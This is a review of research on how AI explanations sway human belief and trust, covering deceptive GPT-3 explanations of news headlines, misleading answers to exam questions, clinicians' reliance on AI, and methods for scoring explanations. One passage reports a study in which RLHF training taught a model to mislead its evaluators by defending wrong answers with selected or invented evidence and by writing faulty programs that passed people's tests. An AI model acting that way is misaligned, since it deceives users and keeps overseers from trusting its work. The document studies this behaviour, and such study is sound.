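In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The interface gave no sources, so participants could judge an explanation's reasoning but not easily check its facts.

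This is a good test because one group saw only labels, which lets us separate the effect of a wrong label from the effect of its explanation. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation that argued for the wrong label raised it by a further 0.32, less than half the effect of the label alone. Wrong labels also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations lowered it further.

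The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional. Another possible explanation is that people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, which would have left deceptive explanations more room to change them. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

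Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity, calling an explanation invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes an example about a headline that the television channel Newsmax planned to expand. GPT-3 supported the headline by writing that Newsmax backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.

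For false headlines, invalid explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones, which is about as much as explanations had added. For true headlines, there was no reliable difference between valid and invalid explanations. So people resisted bad reasoning when the AI argued for something false, but not when it argued against something true. Perhaps a weaker argument is enough to raise doubt. As in the neuroscience experiments, readers could find the flaw in an invalid explanation from the text itself. A valid argument from a false premise has no such flaw, and Danry and colleagues cite earlier research that found such arguments very convincing.

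Scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably predict how much people were swayed. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues think overconfidence may be the reason. But participants seem to have rated their knowledge after reading the AI's explanation, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel better informed, rather than their confidence making them easier to persuade.

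The earlier version also describes a second set of participants, who judged trivia. One of its examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The "honest" explanation describes matte black paint, and the "deceptive" one describes bright orange paint that makes the box easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange. Unless the example is a misprint, several researchers missed a plausible false explanation, although a professional fact-checker had instructed them and they were checking for such errors. The 2025 results concern only headlines, so this item does not affect them.

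### Trust in wrong answers

Fan and colleagues showed an AI's answers to 40 exam-style questions to 205 people from an American university and an online marketplace for small jobs. Ten answers were right and came with sound explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and came with misleading ones. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on, such as the explanation, their own knowledge or their general trust in AI.

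The paper's main claim is that people trusted misleading explanations almost as much as sound ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. This holds only for the roughly 65% of cases in which people said they had relied on the explanation. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

| Cases | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Right answer, sound explanation |
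|---|---|---|
| Person relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Person relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers divided the cases. Participants who recognized a wrong answer would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude them from that row and leave mostly people who noticed nothing wrong. There were still many of them, and their ratings gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right.

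On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.2 points. The same happened in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how factual and authoritative explanations can sound in some subjects, but history is also full of facts, and people did well there. The questions in some subjects may have been harder. In maths and logic, where readers can often rework the answer, people trusted wrong answers a full point less than right ones.

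The experiment could not measure how much of people's trust came from the explanations, because every misleading explanation came with a wrong answer and nobody saw an answer on its own. People may find a wrong answer to a hard medical question just as credible without an explanation. The misleading explanations that people trusted most read like ordinary expert writing, without flattery or emotional appeals, so readers who look for a pushy tone will miss them.

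### Who trusted the misleading explanations?

Fan and colleagues compared how much less each group trusted wrong answers than right ones. A larger difference means the group was better at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

| Group | Drop in trust for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No degree | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 0.59 |
| Doctorate or professional degree | 0.51 |
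| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.14 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 0.60 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 0.57 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.07 |

The oldest group was small. Age and education are also hard to separate, since many people aged 18 to 24 have not had time to finish a degree, and some participants came from a university. The age and education results in the table may reflect the same group of students.

Fan and colleagues also count people who strongly trusted AI beforehand as especially vulnerable. These people trusted all answers more than other groups did, rating wrong ones 4.61 on average and right ones 5.78. But the difference of 1.17 points was also the largest of any group in the table, so by the measure used for age and education, they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether their higher trust makes them vulnerable depends on how they act on it. If they act on any answer they rate above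 the midpoint of the scale, they will act on many wrong ones.

### Repeated exposure

Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Their trust fell by an average of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong did not affect how much they trusted the next one. The paper does not mention any feedback, and people who never learn that an answer was wrong have little reason to trust the next one less.

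The paper also reports a much steeper decline in trust. It counts a trust rating of 3 or less as a "detected" attack, and finds that average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detection but close to 2 after ten in a row. Fan and colleagues interpret this as trust falling each time people detect an attack. But participants who gave ten low ratings in a row probably tended to give low ratings anyway, so the longer sequences select the most distrustful people. The averages would look much the same even if nobody's trust had changed, which makes the slow fall across the whole session the more reliable finding.

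Participants rated their general trust in AI before and after, and it mostly stayed the same. About 10% of people moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way.

### Misleading explanations that nobody intended

An explanation can mislead even when nobody intended it to. Danry and colleagues mention language models that make up facts, and models that have learned from human feedback to agree with the user. Readers are least likely to check an explanation that matches what they already believe.

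*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects people's ability to catch its mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, rewards a model for answers that people approve of or are predicted to approve of. People judged answers a model gave before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each answer. Some answers were about long passages of text and others were computer programs.

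The training made the model's answers more convincing to people but did not make the model better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about passages and 18 for programs. Although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, the trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people thought to run.

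The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule predicted this decline for explanations selected by approval. In these two tasks, being right was evidently not the easiest way to convince people. The time limit matters because people with an hour to read the passage or test the program would have been harder to convince, and a model trained on their approval might have learned something different. The experiment also measured reactions to answers and explanations together, so it does not separate their effects.

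### When people resist

Baer and colleagues note that incorrect explanations raised trust in some studies, while nonsensical ones lowered it in others. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, published by Papenmeier and colleagues in 2019, found that nonsensical explanations lowered trust. People decided whether tweets were fit to publish, with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw no explanations, some saw fairly faithful ones and some saw ones that made little sense.

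For the classifier with 76% accuracy, the nonsensical explanations lowered people's trust ratings, while the faithful ones did not significantly change them. People also showed the most mistrust in how they labelled the tweets when the explanations were nonsensical. They did not make this distinction for the other two classifiers. Trust in the best one fell whichever explanation they saw, and trust in the worst one did not change.

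Most of these results make sense if people react to flaws they can see. Participants could see that an explanation of a tweet was nonsense, that three birds did not match, that a highlighted piece of chocolate had no fault, and sometimes that a conclusion did not follow. Few non-experts could see that a warbler had the wrong head or that a feature belonged to a different style of building. The empty explanations are an exception, since their flaw was easy to see, but that evidence comes from one small study with little at stake.

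Noticing that an explanation was bad did not always help people make the right decision. In the bird and chocolate experiments, people who noticed often rejected a correct answer. Telling people to be more critical of explanations could therefore cause as many wrong decisions as it prevents if the AI is usually right but its explanations are often poor.

Knowing the subject helped more reliably. In Morrison's study, experts were more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice. The AI was right 50% of the time, and experts using its help beat that by about seven percentage points when they read sentences and five when they saw photographs. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers 1.3 points more than wrong ones. In both studies, people could compare the AI's answer with one they had reached themselves.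 The bail study suggests that this kind of expertise is much less useful for judging faithfulness. Its participants knew the law, but they could not use that knowledge to detect that the model was using race.

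## Studies of professionals who use AI explanations

In the experiments with birds and exam questions, people who knew the subject were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Professionals know their subject and see similar cases every day, so they may also be better judges of explanations. In controlled studies, researchers know the right answers and choose who sees an explanation, but the participants' decisions affect no real patients or customers. Observing daily work shows how professionals treat explanations when their decisions have consequences, but it seldom reveals which AI outputs were wrong or what the professionals would have done without an explanation.

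### Data scientists and planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, whose job includes checking models. They asked six data scientists what problems they often ran into, then built six such problems into a task for 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The model in the task used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant had a printed tutorial and one of two tools. One drew SHAP charts, and the other drew charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to show each feature's effect as a separate curve.

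| Planted problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employment listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

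Participants could recognize the last two problems from a general knowledge of machine learning. To find the other four, they had to notice something odd in the charts. They did so in only 11 of 44 chances, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The charts showed the model's behavior accurately, but the data was faulty. The ages filled in as 38 mostly belonged to high earners, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the same faulty data, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. Most participants did not find the problems, even with the charts and a tutorial. But no group worked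 without the tools, so the study does not show that the charts made people miss problems.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. They noticed that something was wrong but blamed the model instead of the explanation. Non-experts in the bird experiment made a similar mistake when mismatched photographs led them to reject the AI's correct answers.

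The rearranged charts did not lower respondents' ratings of the model's readiness for use. About two thirds of respondents rated it highly, although more experienced data scientists were less willing to do so when the charts made no sense. Respondents had no stake in the model and could not explore the data. In their own work they would know more about where the data came from, and might find it harder to ignore a strange chart.

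### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to The Hospitalist's account of the design, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

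Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and explanations than without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm, according to a 2023 summary by Patient Safety Learning. The 4.4-point gain reflects the prediction and explanation together, so it does not show how much the explanation contributed.

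This result is more troubling than the one from the bail study, where the explanations hid the model's use of race, because here the explanations revealed the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that they showed the model focused on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. But a highlighted bone shows only where the model focused, and the clinician still has to work out what that means for the diagnosis. Some may not have tried, and others may have assumed that the model had detected something they could not see.

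The clinicians also had only a written case and an image. At a bedside they could have examined the patient again or asked a colleague. Explanations did not protect them from a bad prediction in the experiment, but the experiment may overstate how often the prediction would have led to a wrong diagnosis in practice.

### What explanations add to a prediction

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare predictions that come with explanations to predictions alone. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training. Participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both an estimate and an explanation. The explanations matched parts of the image to parts of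 the model's training images, in effect showing that the fetus looked like one of a known age.

Participants' average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The last improvement could easily be chance (p = .6). The model's own error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. They agreed with 70% of them before they had explanations and only 73% afterwards.

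Individual results varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants' estimates became less accurate with explanations. Average confidence still rose at each stage, from 3.18 to 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Ratings of trust in the model did not rise, and by the end of the study participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own practice.

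Participants who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve their estimates (a correlation of .74). Unusually, people's opinions of the explanations were a good guide to the explanations' effect on them. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, in which doctors' ratings of the usefulness of explanations did not predict how much the explanations influenced their prescribing. In a group of ten, one or two people can produce a correlation this strong, so the result needs repeating.

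The task was also unfamiliar to the sonographers, who normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it and had no training in judging it by eye. The paper's statistical test treated the ten people's results at two stages as if they came from two separate groups, which makes a small improvement harder to detect.

Larger studies of medical images have found small average gains from explanations.

| Professionals | With the AI's prediction | With prediction and explanation | Reliable difference? |
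|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ultrasound clinicians | Average error of 15.7 days | Average error of 14.3 days | No |
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct | No |
| 76 dermatologists looking for melanoma | 79.9% balanced accuracy | 82.7% balanced accuracy | Yes |

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes the study of neurosurgeons, who were 82.5% accurate without AI and were shown heatmaps as explanations. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, and the one it described as most rigorous used participants who were not experts.

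The dermatologists' result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. It is measured in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless marks that people classify correctly. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since anyone's score varies a little from one attempt to the next. When an effect is this small compared with how much individual changes vary, a study of ten people would usually miss it. The sonographer study therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

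Written reasoning may be more useful to professionals than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a language model's diagnoses in different formats. Physicians who saw step-by-step explanations were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. A physician can check whether a scan shows the sign an explanation mentions, and whether that sign supports the diagnosis. This fits the result for law school questions, where readers could also compare each step with the problem.

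Nicolson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians choosing antidepressants with the help of an AI made worse choices when it explained its incorrect recommendations.

### Doctors, medical students and lay people

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of people with and without medical training. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors on skin disease. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Participants saw a prediction with the model's confidence and one of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The AI was wrong in about two of every 12 cases.

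Lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy the most, by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for a prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered their accuracy the most, by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for a prediction alone.

Doctors had a harder task because they had to name the disease instead of choosing between two options. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson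 uses the explanation to form an opinion.

This conclusion is less certain because the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so a misleading explanation could not have lowered their score by much. Some doctors might also have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, which would leave the score unchanged. To find out whether doctors resisted bad advice, researchers would have to count how often the doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

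Xu and colleagues tried to rule out the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the doctors. Students relied on the AI more than doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also classed people as "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among students and people with less expertise in skin disease.

But a person can fit this definition without deferring to the AI. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 of the cases each doctor saw. If doctors ignored it and were right 11.5% of the time, about three quarters would get all of those cases wrong. Students may therefore have appeared more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology. The comparison supports the view that expertise helps, but it can't show whether experts are better at judging an explanation or just more likely to know the answer.

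Written explanations also had mixed value for doctors. Doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by about 26 points with predictions alone. Zewe's article reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of .49, compared with .08 without AI. Doctors who read them were therefore better at recognizing which of their diagnoses to doubt, which could matter if they referred those patients to a specialist.

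Doctors were also more likely to be classified as deferential when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was with written explanations. But each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 19 doctors, so this increase represents three or four people.

Years of practice seem to predict who benefits from AI explanations less well than knowledge of the particular task does. Nicolson and colleagues found no link between experience and who benefited from explanations. They also describe work by Yu and colleagues in which experience did not clearly predict which clinicians would benefit from an AI's predictions. In an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, explanations could help clinicians who were not experts in the task but did not significantly improve the experts' performance.

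### What happens over months of use

An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot show how people treat explanations once they use an AI system routinely. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a five-site hospital system through its first year with software that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The 42 participants were doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while using the software.

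Planning became 15% faster, and the plans improved slightly, but staff described checking less. One dosimetrist used to make three or four plans by hand for comparison but now often stopped at one or two. Another participant said, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to. This was an informal exercise, and people who already fear losing a skill may judge their own performance harshly.

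Staff relaxed more on some cases than on others. One senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt secure even on complex cases. If this pattern is general, the people who most need explanations would also be the least likely to question what they read.

Staff asked for help deciding when to rely on the AI. Ehsan and colleagues added notes that showed what coworkers had done in earlier cases, and why. The notes explained people's decisions instead of the model's, and could include facts missing from the model's data, such as visa restrictions that limited a foreign patient's treatment. Participants said that seeing coworkers overrule the AI made them less likely to accept its plans automatically. The study had no comparison group without the notes, so the evidence for this benefit comes only from participants' own reports.

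*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 months of research with a Norwegian team developing a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the model on nine infants. They saw each prediction only after deciding what to do next, to limit any effect on treatment.

The developers had expected clinicians to want methods such as SHAP, but when asked what explanations would be useful, the clinicians could not say. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The first prediction agreed with the clinicians' view and drew little interest. The model gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked to see what the model had seen in the video.

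The team also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same sign. The team then built a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the stretches with high estimates. For the third infant, the clinicians found a clenched fist in one of these stretches. Hanne said, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees."

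The graph showed when the estimate rose, but not what in the video caused the rise. The clinicians themselves attributed the rise to the fist. They may have been right, but the model could have responded to another movement or to something in the background. Either way, the graph helped them look again at a particular part of the video and form their own view.

The model and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The model estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and reassessed the infant's movements, but the reassessment did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. Sporsem and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians used the prediction without simply accepting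 it. Whether the closer monitoring was justified depends on the child's later diagnosis, which clinicians can usually make with confidence only at one to two years of age.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care once each, for 45 to 60 minutes. They conclude that explanations matter when clinicians first decide whether to trust a tool, and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it. None of the participants reported using AI-driven tools to support decisions, so their answers are predictions about how they would come to trust such a tool.

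Eleven of the 14 participants said trust would depend on repeated use and on whether the tool's predictions proved right. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The interviewers also showed them two cases in which different explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. Participants were not very concerned, since they would examine the patient anyway. But the alert was correct in both cases, so the exercise could not show whether a poor explanation would have helped them recognize a false alarm.

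### Is growing indifference to explanations justified?

A professional who stops reading explanations may have learned when the AI is reliable, or may have stopped checking its output. The two are easy to confuse because people can check the output without reading the explanation. For example, a nurse who skips the reasons for an alert but examines the patient is still checking. The dosimetrist who made fewer plans for comparison was checking less, regardless of what explanations the software provided.

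Ignoring explanations can be sensible if they don't help people catch mistakes. The results for neurosurgeons suggest that some heatmaps may not help, and the results for the biased model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues suggest that even an explanation that reveals a fault may not. Clinicians might do more good by spending that time looking at the patient or the scan.

Neither overall accuracy nor how often people open explanations shows whether their trust is well founded. Suppose a specialist reviews 1,000 AI treatment plans, 20 of which are faulty, and corrects three quarters of the faulty plans they check closely but none of those they don't.

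| What the specialist checks closely | Plans checked | Faulty plans among those checked | Faulty plans caught | Acceptable plans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 99.5% |
| Plans that look unusual | 200 | 16 | 12 | 99.2% |
| A random fifth of plans | 200 | 4 | 3 | 98.3% |

Counting how many plans people check makes someone who checks unusual plans look as indifferent as someone who checks at random. Their overall results differ by less than one percentage point, but the person who checks unusual plans catches 60% of the faulty ones, compared with only 15% for the person who checks at random. A hospital therefore needs to know which plans staff check and how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

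When an AI rarely makes mistakes, it is difficult to measure whether professionals still check its advice, because each person sees only a few mistakes. Researchers can instead plant mistakes in a test that does not affect treatment. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Such a test can show whether explanations still influence people who say they no longer pay attention to them. To measure whether people still check the dose itself, researchers would have to change the dose too.

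Researchers can also record the professional's judgement before they see the AI's, as happened with the infants in Norway. Once the children are old enough for a confident diagnosis, researchers could check whether the clinicians or the model was right when they disagreed. Nine infants are too few for this, since about nine in ten children in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy.

Trust in a model can also stop being justified. Ten of the 11 data scientists recognized that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today. A clinician may have less reason to consider this risk when a hospital updates its software or starts treating different patients, and a good record from last year can make the change harder to notice.

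Finally, people need to keep the skills that let them check an AI. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues that documented a loss of skill among endoscopists after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed. If checking an AI depends on being able to do the task, people whose unaided performance declines may also get worse at checking, even while their results with AI remain good.

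Some of the cancer specialists found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another started a weekly contest in which colleagues predicted the software's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The contest was an everyday form of forward simulation, and the team could have recorded the guesses to see whether its understanding of the software improved over the year.

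## Methods for scoring explanations on several criteria and over time

The dosimetrists' weekly contest could show how well they predict the planning software, but not whether they catch its faulty plans. An explanation can help with one task and not the other, and neither result would show that the explanation is faithful. The biased hospital model's explanations revealed its flaw but did not protect clinicians from it, so a single score could be high or low depending on which effect the researcher measured. Researchers have therefore developed questionnaires, lists of criteria and staged procedures that score several properties separately.

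### Checklists, ratings and tests

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, collects instruments for judging both explanations and the people who use them. The table gives examples of the main kinds.

| Instrument | Who completes it | Sample item or task |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not build the system | Is the explanation sufficiently detailed? (yes or no) |
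| Satisfaction scale | Users, after working with the system | "This explanation of how the [tool] works seems complete" (1 to 5) |
| Mental-model tests | Users | Predict the system's output, say how confident you are, and give a reason |
| Trust scale | Users | "I am wary of the [tool]" (1 to 5) |
| Performance measures | Users working with the system | Number of cases needed to reach a set standard |

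The checklist and the satisfaction scale have almost the same items. Hoffman and colleagues keep them separate because an explanation that looks good to a researcher may still leave users unsatisfied. Neither instrument requires anyone to compare the explanation with the model, so neither measures faithfulness. The satisfaction scale measures how well users feel they understand, which predicted test scores poorly in the experiments described earlier.

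The trust scale measures how much people trust a system, not whether it deserves their trust. For one item, people rate whether they can count on the system to be correct all the time. Agreeing raises their trust score, even if the system makes errors and they are wrong to agree. Researchers therefore need to compare trust ratings with a record of when the system was right.

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one test of people's mental models (their understanding of the system). In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. To save effort, researchers could give these tests to 10 or 12 people and measure only task performance in later studies if the two agree, but that is too few people to establish agreement. With 12 people, an observed correlation of .5 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about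 −.1 to .8.

The satisfaction scale has had some early checks but no full validation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each proposed item was needed, and dropped one that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The printed test statistic, 0.455, does not fit the p-value and is probably a misprint for 4.55. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements, so the check provides little evidence about how people would rate explanations whose flaws they cannot see.

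The 2018 paper concluded that the scale was valid, but the 2023 paper describes the authors' own tests as small and calls for more psychometric research. A fuller validation would resemble the one in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), which used 1,440 participants to test which questionnaire items belong together.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people used six scales, including satisfaction, understandability and trust, to compare two kinds of explanation of why an AI had classified product reviews as fake or genuine. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99, and trust correlated with each of them at .95 or more. Only the scale for mental effort was clearly distinct. A study that reports gains in all three may therefore be reporting the same result three times.

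Studies also use different versions of the satisfaction scale. The 2023 paper lists seven items, while *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses eight, including one about knowing when to trust the model. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) lists Hoffman's seven items but attributes them to a framework by Nauta and colleagues, and says they assess "perceived correctness". A quick reader might think the study had measured whether the explanations were correct.

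### Lists of properties

Nauta and colleagues' framework (2023) is a list of twelve properties. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe its three groups:

- *Content:* correctness (faithfulness), completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation distinguishes this output from others) and covariate complexity (how complicated its features are).
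- *Presentation:* compactness, composition and confidence.
- *User:* context, coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability.

Dembinsky and colleagues made a shorter list of seven criteria for measures that a computer can calculate without human participants. They found 362 publications that proposed such a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The table shows how many groups fully address each criterion, and some groups address two.

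| Criterion | What it asks | Groups of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | Is the explanation short? | 5 |
| Plausibility | Does it match what people expect? | 12 |
| Coverage | Does every output get an explanation? | 2 |
| Fidelity | Does it reflect the model's actual reasoning? | 18 |
| Continuity | Do similar cases get similar explanations? | 6 |
| Consistency | Does the method give the same result when repeated? | 2 |
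| Efficiency | Is it quick to compute? | 1 |

Researchers can have many measures for a property and still measure it poorly. The most common approach, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer, such as the parts of an image that people marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparing explanations with human markings tends to test plausibility instead of fidelity. They also suggest comparing an explanation with a random one, because few measures come with a threshold for a good score.

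The list also covers natural-language explanations poorly, though these are the kind chatbot users see most often. The review found that 25 groups of measures had published uses for feature attributions or could plausibly be adapted to them, but it found direct support for using only two with natural-language explanations. Researchers could adapt others, but have yet to show that the adapted versions work.

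### Testing in stages

Evaluators need more than a list of criteria to judge an explanation that meets some and fails others. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose testing the criteria in a fixed order. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and designed the procedure for AI tools used by doctors.

1. *Consistency:* does the explanation stay similar when the input changes slightly? (Dembinsky and colleagues call this continuity.)
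2. *Plausibility:* does it match what an expert would point to?
3. *Fidelity:* is it faithful to the model?
4. *Usefulness:* does it help medical professionals do the task better or faster?

A method has to pass the first three stages before researchers spend experts' time on the fourth.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three stages on two heatmap methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was. Heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the radiation dose or rotated the images, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. One method, Ablation CAM, matched the lesions much better than the other, Eigen CAM, which made it more plausible, and it also did better on fidelity. Since the same method did better on both, the researchers could not tell whether the order of those two stages matters.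 They did not test usefulness and set no pass marks, so neither method failed a stage.

The order does matter when a model relies on the wrong evidence. Lago and colleagues describe a model that tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight that information and score badly on plausibility. Under their procedure, the explanation method would fail at the second stage, before anyone found that it accurately reflected the model, and the hospital would discard an explanation that could have exposed the fault.

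One defence of the procedure is that it tests methods on many images and does not reject individual explanations for being surprising. If researchers already know that a model relies on the lesions in an image, a method whose heatmaps repeatedly miss them is probably faulty. But researchers often want an explanation because they don't know what the model relies on.

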